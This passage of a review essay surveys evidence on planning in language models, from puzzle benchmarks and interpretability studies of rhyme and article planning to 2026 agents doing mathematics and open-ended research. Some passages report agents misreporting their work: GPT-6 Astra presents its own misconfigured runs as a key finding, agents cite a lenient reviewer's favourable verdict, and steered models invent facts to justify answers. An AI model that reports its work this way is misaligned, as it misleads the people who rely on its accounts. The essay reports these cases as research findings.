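In a final test, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to pick one. The program made the move and called the model again with the new position. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor at planning even when they don't have to keep track of the rules.

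That conclusion is probably too strong. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same puzzles with a single reply per puzzle, so it had some ability that this test did not show. Each call gave it the current position and the previous move, but not the earlier positions it had to avoid or any plan it had made. The model could therefore start on a sensible route in one call, then choose a different sensible route in the next and undo its progress.

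The test does show how much success depends on judging moves. Pushkin and Abbe got good results on Tower of Hanoi by calling the model separately for each move, with a prompt that explained how to pick a good move. In the 8-puzzle, the model had to decide for itself which moves brought it closer to the goal, and GPT-4 had been weak at the same kind of judgement in Mondal and colleagues' planner.

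Agents have a similar problem. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 Blocksworld tasks from past competitions. In the direct method, the model wrote a whole plan, and if a program found it invalid, the model started again without being told why. In the agent method, the model took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the result and could start over. Each method had three minutes per task.

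The agent solved 68 tasks and the direct method solved 65. The researchers ran each method only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The agent also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. It gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, but the direct method solved four of them.

Göbel and colleagues contrast this with coding agents, which gain a lot from working step by step. A coding agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong. The simulator showed the agent where the blocks were and when it had reached the goal, but not whether an action had helped, so the agent had to judge its own progress. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because no version of the agent received outside feedback on its progress.

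### Results on late-2026 models

GPT-6 models do very well on more everyday planning problems. In *BANGLAPLAN*, Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) wrote 1,000 problems in Bangla about schedules, journeys and sharing out supplies, with answers that a program can check. In one problem, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then travel for 25 minutes. The student can arrive in time if the gate closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30.

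GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7% of the problems right, even on a low reasoning setting. It recognised 99.6% of the impossible ones, whereas o1-preview had recognised only 27% of the impossible Blocksworld goals. The smaller GPT-6 Luna got 85.1% right overall. Reasoning helped here too, raising Qwen3.5-27B's score from 30.9% to 80.3%.

These results are not directly comparable with the Blocksworld ones because many of the problems are about scheduling, which mainly involves allocating time and resources. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that such problems are in theory easier than classical planning, where each action changes which actions are possible next.

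The same model can still fail at longer tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) describes simulated research campaigns in which an agent must divide a fixed budget between stages and keep useful notes. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short campaigns but only 8 of the 14 eight-stage campaigns, while a scripted program solved 13.

### Recall, routine or search

A valid plan shows that the actions work, but not how the model found them. When the tasks are public, there is a serious possibility that the model reproduced solutions from its training text. Göbel and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote shorter plans than a search program that repeatedly looked for shorter ones. But a good routine for Blocksworld could also produce short plans. Lawsen cites work showing that simple methods designed for Blocksworld can quickly find plans close to the shortest.

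A learned routine could explain many of the results on Corrêa and colleagues' new tasks, but recall of whole solutions can't, especially for the plans with hundreds of actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works without search. It takes at most four actions per block, two to put it on the table and two to put it in place, so a task with 477 blocks needs at most 1,908 actions. An elevator can likewise carry passengers one at a time, so GPT-5 may have needed great accuracy but little foresight to produce its plan with 1,729 actions.

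To use a routine, the model still has to find one that suits the rules, even when the names are meaningless, and apply it without losing track of the state. This is planning in a limited sense, since the model uses the routine because it leads to the goal, but it doesn't have to compare possible futures at each step.

The 8-puzzle has no routine as simple as this, because putting one tile in place often means disturbing others that are already right. This may partly explain why GPT-5-Thinking did so poorly on it, while GPT-5 could handle much longer plans in other domains.

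Sokoban provides stronger evidence of foresight. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a solver has to foresee this before pushing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for the best search program. When the tasks were disguised, Gemini solved 14, though it had recognised the game, and GPT-5 solved 7. Some of these tasks had only a few boxes and may have needed little foresight, but ordinary models such as GPT-4.1 solved none of them. A reasoning model can look ahead by trying out pushes in its written working, or its network might do so internally before it writes a move, and the finished plan would look the same either way.

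## Studies of the network's internals for signs of planning

To find out whether a network plans ahead, researchers have to examine its internal activity as well as the text it writes. Most have used tasks far simpler than Sokoban, such as rhyming couplets, where it is obvious which later word a plan would have to contain. They have found many models that plan a few words ahead, though they disagree about how much planning occurs. There is much less evidence on how a network chooses the steps of a longer solution.

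### Reading activations and changing them

In probing, researchers record a network's activations (the lists of numbers in its layers) as it processes many texts. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as a word that the model will write later. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about that word.

A probe may be able to predict a network's later output from its activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task needs no plan. Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect what the network does afterwards.

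In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see how the output changes. They can set some activations to zero or add a steering vector, as in the experiments on backtracking. In activation patching, they replace activations with ones recorded while the model processed a different text. If changing the supposed plan changes the later words as expected, the network was using those activations. A large enough change of any kind can disrupt a network, so careful studies also try random or unrelated changes for comparison.

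### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the best-known intervention study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the network to break that part's activity into 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable idea, such as a particular word. This let them trace which features had contributed to each word of the output. They then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

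Researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This suggests that it didn't improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to suit the new ending. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green". These changes affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

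Lindsey and colleagues then added the features for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, adding the "green" feature after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

This is strong evidence that the network can write towards a word represented in its activity, but weaker evidence that it usually plans its rhymes this way. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the model had not planned the word or their method missed the features. They also report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successful cases.

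### A two-part test

Hanna and Ameisen turned these observations into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that does two things:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write that word or idea, at some point after the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

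The second condition excludes cases where a model has already represented an answer but the answer does not affect the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the network may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would probably come next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not shaped the words before it.

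A sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is" can meet both conditions. The next word should be "a" or "an", depending on a noun that the model has not written yet. In the version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the process goes roughly like this:

1. At the word "is", features for "accountant" become active.
2. They activate other features that promote the word "an".
3. The model writes "an" and then "accountant".

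Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models on 458 prompts of this kind, of which 105 needed "an" and the rest "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the "a" and "an" prompts separately. All five models were right on more than 80% of the "a" prompts. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes did, but only the 14-billion-parameter model was right on more than 80% of the "an" prompts.

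Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the models worse at writing "an". Making those features five times as strong corrected many failures, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, while strengthening random features did not help. The mid-sized models therefore had some of the mechanism, but it often did not activate. Neither change much affected prompts that needed "a", probably because "a" is so common that a model can get it right by default.

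Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test to address the possible objection that the network treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so has nothing to plan. The prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because only one dog remains, and a model is unlikely to have learned "is 1 dog" as a unit. They found planning features here too. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog". A Spanish version, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful.

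In all these examples, the model plans only one word further ahead than usual. Couplets require planning further ahead than that, and the Qwen3 models did little backward planning when writing them. They typically started the second line without preparing for its ending. Near the end of that line, features that marked the end of a poetic line directed the network back to the first line to retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

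To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion version normally rhymed about 60% of the time. To test backward planning, they took second lines written with and without this change, removed the last word, and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the lines written with the change had been leading up to that rhyme, they should have been easier to finish with it, but they were no easier. However, the 14-billion version sometimes seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

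Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a network learns backward planning late because it has to learn a separate method for each kind of task, and simpler ways of improving its predictions come first. Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued, the training text always supplies the correct earlier words. Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning because it makes a model continue from its own words, but these experiments do not test that.

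### How common planning is and where it happens

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?* after testing 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering vectors instead of features. For example, they made one vector by comparing lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", then added it to a single token of a new prompt. After a first line about a house of "reddish brick", one model would normally write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

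Steering the last word of the first line worked in every model. With steering, all but the models worst at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original one without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. If a model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another word with that sound more often than chance, the line was helping to set up its rhyme. Every model passed this test, and lines written under steering set up their new rhymes about as well. In a separate test with questions, steering towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also changed the article before it from "an" to "a" in all 23 models. The researchers therefore call this kind of planning universal. Nearly half of the models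 were base models, which generally showed weaker planning than the tuned versions. So pretraining alone can produce some latent planning, and later training seems to strengthen it.

This appears to contradict the result on Qwen3 couplets, since Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3. Differences between the two tests for backward planning probably explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, so it could often produce the rhyme whatever the line said. Maar and colleagues kept only the line itself, which makes a small influence easier to detect. Beating chance is also a modest standard, because one helpful word just before the rhyme may be enough. In the model they examined most closely, the rhyme mainly affected words towards the end of the line. Small adjustments of this kind may be common even if few models build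 a whole line around its last word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the location of the plan in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, which on its own would suggest planning before the second line. They then tried activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear". They ran the "fright" version but replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" version. When they did this at the rhyme word, the model could write "and hoped that someone would appear".

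The table shows how often the output switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one token.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The activity at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B. Around layer 30 of the model's 62, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the units that copy information from one token to another. The percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is very large.

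The other models apparently attend to the first line's rhyme word while they write the second line. That is compatible with improvising, because a model could attend to "fright" only at the point where it needs a rhyme. Steering the rhyme word is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself, since it may have the same effect as changing the first line. The better evidence in Maar and colleagues' study is that the words before the new rhyme changed too.

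The two studies largely agree on location. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than either.

| Study | Models | Later word affects earlier words | Where the plan or rhyme is controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in the poems that showed planning | Line break |
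| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes for "a" and "an", little in couplets | End of the first line |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open-weight models | Yes, but less in small models | Rhyme word, and also the line break in two Gemma models |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open-weight models | Not measured | Rhyme word, moving to the line break in Gemma 3 27B |

A network may use the information at the line break even if a test finds no effect there. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from using just the rhyme word or just the line break, the model still planned fairly well. It failed only when they blocked both. Other models might also have a backup copy of the information that Ma and Rui's test could not reveal.

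Signs of rhyme planning also appear in larger, newer models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Translated activations from Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, showed "rabbit" as the planned ending of a couplet before the model wrote it. Like probing, this method shows that the information is present. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

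### Why the first step can be a bad one

If a network can plan, it may seem odd that its first steps are often poor. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that a prompt written by a person looks slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model starts out relying too much on habit. In simplified form, their account says that

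P(s | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | s) × P(s)

where s is a possible full response and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(s) is the prior, or how likely the model is to produce that response in this kind of task in general. P(prompt | s) measures how well the response fits this particular prompt.

Suppose the habitual response has a prior of 0.8 and a better one 0.2. If the model can't easily tell which one the prompt calls for, the fit might be 0.5 for the habitual response and 0.6 for the better one, which gives the habitual response a 77% chance. As the model writes, its own text makes the context more familiar, and the fits might change to 0.1 and 0.9. The better response now has a 69% chance, so the model has changed its plan, but the text still contains the first steps of the old one.

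Yan and colleagues looked for signs of planning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one experiment, the models wrote 60 guesses at the heights of random adults, and the researchers measured how well the models' activations predicted the number eight tokens ahead. The predictions were weaker early in the list, but later they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The models may have been settling on a plan, or they may have fallen into a repetitive pattern because they always chose the most likely token. Such a pattern would make later numbers easy to predict without any planning.

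In the other experiment, the researchers gave the models 64 random numbers and asked them to generate more from the same distribution. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the researchers replaced the examples with 64 numbers that Llama had generated, its first number averaged 9.4. The bias shrank for five of the seven averages tested but grew for the other two, and Qwen showed no significant difference for any of them.

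The account might help explain why about 60% of GPT-4's chains in the Game of 24 had already failed after their first step. But the evidence so far comes from tasks that involve listing numbers, where there is no solution to plan, and the researchers did not intervene on the activations.

### Looking inside longer reasoning

In Ma and Rui's data, the second line of a couplet is only about eight tokens long, and any of several words would usually work as the rhyme. Solving a hard problem, by contrast, can mean rejecting an attractive first step because of where it leads much later. The rhyme studies do not show that a language model does this internally, and Ma and Rui say their method does not yet cover multi-step reasoning. Earlier research did find internal signs that a network had learned to look ahead in the narrower setting of chess.

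Lindsey and colleagues found more than one step of reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate fact, although they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. This is good evidence that the model combined facts internally, but it doesn't show that the model chose between different ways to reach the answer.

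*Unlocking the Future* (2024), an early study, examined two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on the planning puzzle Blocksworld. Yan and colleagues cite it among the studies that found mostly short-range planning.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model while the models wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. The researchers had trained the smaller model on these tasks by reinforcement learning. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. After the smaller model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. The results for Qwen3-32B were almost the same.

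On easier questions about general knowledge, the probes could detect a rough idea of the answer near the start, but this early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models work mostly from one step to the next and do not plan far ahead.

That conclusion is reasonable for the final answer, but a solver can have a plan without knowing its result. Someone about to do a long division knows the steps but not the quotient. Xu and colleagues partly address this by also probing for upcoming words and for the length of the reasoning. They could predict words far ahead only on tasks with a very regular pattern. They could predict the length on the digit-counting task, but a longer sequence takes longer to count, so a probe could succeed without detecting a plan.

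On some tasks, a model's answer can often be predicted from its internal activations before it starts writing out its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested this in five small models on yes/no questions. Given one case where the model went on to answer yes and one where it answered no, a probe of the activations identified which was which more than 90% of the time on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the figure was only 69% to 88%. Steering the models towards the other answer often changed their replies, and they sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as one model's claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

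This looks like planning over a whole paragraph by Hanna and Ameisen's test, because an internal answer shapes the words that lead up to it. But the model is justifying an answer instead of working out how to reach one. The researchers also steered the model at every token of the reply, so they may have influenced each sentence directly, not only through an early plan. In a reasoning model, the same kind of steering rarely changed the answer.

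Other results on reasoning models are mixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision to use a tool before it had written any reasoning. Steering changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the change. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) found that the decision of a model trained to reason about whether to intervene or abstain became clearly readable only near the end of its reasoning. When the model had to decide without reasoning, the decision was readable at the start.

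Some of these probes may have detected the next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning about problems with several possible answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another probe at the same place predicted the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, against about 19% for guessing. The probe could not predict the final answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but it was right 86% of the time one token before.

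In a different test, with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, a probe could read the final answer from the network's internals more easily than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed between the two tests, so Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the result.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) comes closest to testing a multi-step plan by intervention. It uses activation patching to find the stage at which a network determines which operations a maths word problem needs. The researchers paired related problems that the model could solve, then replaced the activations over one question with those from the other. Before layer 22, the replacement had its full effect on the probability of the final answer. By layer 36, only 21% of the effect remained, which suggests that the network had by then passed on most of the information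 it needed from the question. But those activations also carry the numbers and facts in the problem, so replacing them changes much more than a plan. A sharper test would change only the operation intended for a later step and check whether the model's first step changed to prepare for it.

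## Observations of models on long, open-ended work

Most studies of a network's internal activity have covered short tasks where the researchers already knew what a plan would have to contain. In 2026, models also worked for hours or days on problems that nobody had divided into steps for them. A model from OpenAI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, while other strong models did poorly on research questions whose answers no program could check. The people running these projects rarely varied one factor at a time, so the reasons for the models' successes and failures are less clear than the results.

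### OpenAI's mathematics papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6%. That is a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, but most of the attempts failed.

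Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Tree of Thoughts, the researchers chose what counted as a step and wrote code that set when GPT-4 judged one. OpenAI's model seems to have made more of these choices itself. But a single prompt can contain a lot of advice, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

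Some of the finished papers show a problem split into parts. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method of telling whether any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula. It depends on two other new results, each with its own paper in the release.

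This is decomposition on a much larger scale than in GSM8K word problems. But a finished proof shows only the division that worked. The model may have planned the proof, setting out to prove the two smaller results because the main proof needed them, or it may have already had them and noticed, without planning, that they were useful.

OpenAI published less about how the model checked its work. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which Leech and colleagues describe as compressed accounts of its attempts. A summary may mention that the model dropped an approach, but researchers need full transcripts to count how many checks the model made and how many of them changed the argument.

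The best evidence that the proofs are right comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in October, and OpenAI planned to add more. Lean is an external verifier that almost never accepts a wrong step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This can be fairly easy. For example, one result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

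The model's own checking was less reliable. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. As with a word problem divided between prompts, one mistake spoiled the parts that depended on it. The model missed this error, which a complete Lean proof would have exposed. By October 10, fourteen more proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

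Lean may have played little part in finding the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI had released ten earlier results by an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. If the October results came about in the same way, the model had no proof checker to verify its intermediate steps. It must then have judged many of them well, because errors compound over a long proof.

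### One agent or ten thousand

The average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive chat service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, while Gemini's reasoning in the planning tests was limited to about 65,000. A model that writes that much may need outside code to store intermediate results and feed them back to it. The computing could have gone into one long attempt or several separate ones.

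OpenAI has used a very different arrangement for at least one problem. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. The agents communicated and exchanged intermediate results, according to *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a blog post by the company noze.

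That many agents need some way to divide the work and decide which results to pass on. The model might have organised this itself, or OpenAI might have written a scaffold that did. The proof is equally impressive either way, but it would show that the model could break down the problem and coordinate the parts only if the model did the organising. OpenAI also says the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure. The description "a single prompt to a single agent" therefore fits most of the October results but may not fit the most important ones.

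### Research questions with no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that no proof checker could grade. They gave the agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results, a method they call a shadow evaluation. The agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

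The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credits for experiments, but no hints about promising approaches. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, could detect that new data differ from what it has seen before.

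| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring different approaches | Planned 42 hours, settled on one after 5 | Committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
| Share of model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Authors' overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents could split up the work well enough to begin. They reviewed the literature and proposed hypotheses close to the ones the authors had started with. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems, including four rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and Kapoor had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

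The agents were much worse at judging what the experiments meant. Each agent began with its best and most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset and dropped it when the test failed. It then moved on to the next best idea, and so ended up with its weakest. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the crossword search when it rejected rare words that were correct. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

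The agents caught some of their own mistakes. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment seemed to reverse its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The Personas agent tested a rival method fairly and accepted that the result overturned its main claim. These checks changed the papers, whereas most checks in reasoning transcripts don't change the output.

The agents had more trouble acting on criticism of the whole project. Each could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. The reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that human graders later found, such as the hand-picked personality traits in the Personas experiments. But it listed them among many smaller complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better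 experiments. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

Fifteen rejections of bad papers also don't show that the reviewer could recognise a good one, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Kirgis and colleagues make this point and say they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. To measure false rejections, they would need to give the same reviewer some papers that deserved acceptance.

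The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, since the agents' own reviews were nearly as negative and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

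### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on the kind of work its employees do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its staff graded the output against the standard they expect of each other, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

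*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made when it had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Each action may have looked reasonable on its own, but the model needed to investigate why so many answers were missing, and the task did not require this.

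Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

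That preference matters for any scaffold that lets a model revise until it judges its draft good enough, because a model that rates its draft above a better human version may stop revising too early. The finding agrees with the earlier experiments in which models judged their own answers too leniently, but here the models chose their own version even with a better one available for comparison.

The result that no model passed any task depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Before the October report, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping a task that has become too easy is reasonable, but results on the remaining tasks then understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do. In November, two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor,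 though not as well as it expects of an employee.

### When the task itself gives feedback

Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. The same contrast appears within each of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, where the agents dealt well with crashes but badly with weak experiments. A crash produces an error message, and running the program again shows whether the crash is fixed. An experiment that is too small to settle the question still runs and returns a normal-looking number. This comparison is useful because the model, scaffold and budget were the same for both parts of a project.

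A clear score can also make extra time more useful. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set quality in as few steps as possible. The company Prime Intellect started its agents from a version that took 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 had reduced the step count to 3,010 after one day, closing about 41% of the gap, and to 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing about 82%. After each change, the agent could see whether the step count had fallen. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

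However, an agent can't tell from a score which idea to try next. Prime Intellect reports that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and that the best ones used ingredients similar to those in the literature. The agents could therefore make considerable progress by combining known techniques and keeping whatever improved the score. The October mathematics is more surprising because a half-finished proof has no score that improves as it gets closer to the goal.

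Clear feedback could also matter mainly during training. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers, but no program can check whether an experiment is convincing. A model might therefore be better at judging a proof than a research plan, even when it gets no feedback on either while working. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help close this gap by providing the reward in training, as DeepSeek's verifier did for proofs. These observations can't separate the effect of feedback during training from its effect during the task, because models have had both in mathematics and coding.

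### The model, the scaffold and the selection of results

Kirgis and colleagues changed the model and the scaffold together in their repeat experiment, so a fault in OpenClaw alone is unlikely to have caused the failures, but a better scaffold might still prevent them. Running the same model with several scaffolds on the same problem could show more about the scaffold's contribution. People also helped in small ways, by fixing a bug in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing.

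The number of attempts is just as important. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 18% of the time. If a proof checker then picked out the success, people might credit the model with good judgement when it had only made many attempts. This effect can be large. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 nearly matched a tree search when it made 150 direct guesses and a perfect checker picked out the correct ones. For the October mathematics, only the average computing per result is known, and an average of three hours could include some problems that took minutes and others that took days.

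Companies also choose which results to publish. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October figure of about 4,000 is an improvement because it lets readers calculate a success rate. But when an attempt fails, the model may either recognise that it has no proof and report only what it can establish, or produce a false proof that a person or a program has to reject.

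The 372 published problems would look the same whether the model or someone else filtered out the failures, but the two cases would lead to opposite conclusions about self-evaluation. If the model itself set aside most of the unsolved problems, it was good at telling a proof from an incomplete argument. If it wrote thousands of false proofs and someone else removed them, it was a very productive source of ideas that depended on an external verifier, which is roughly the role that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024.

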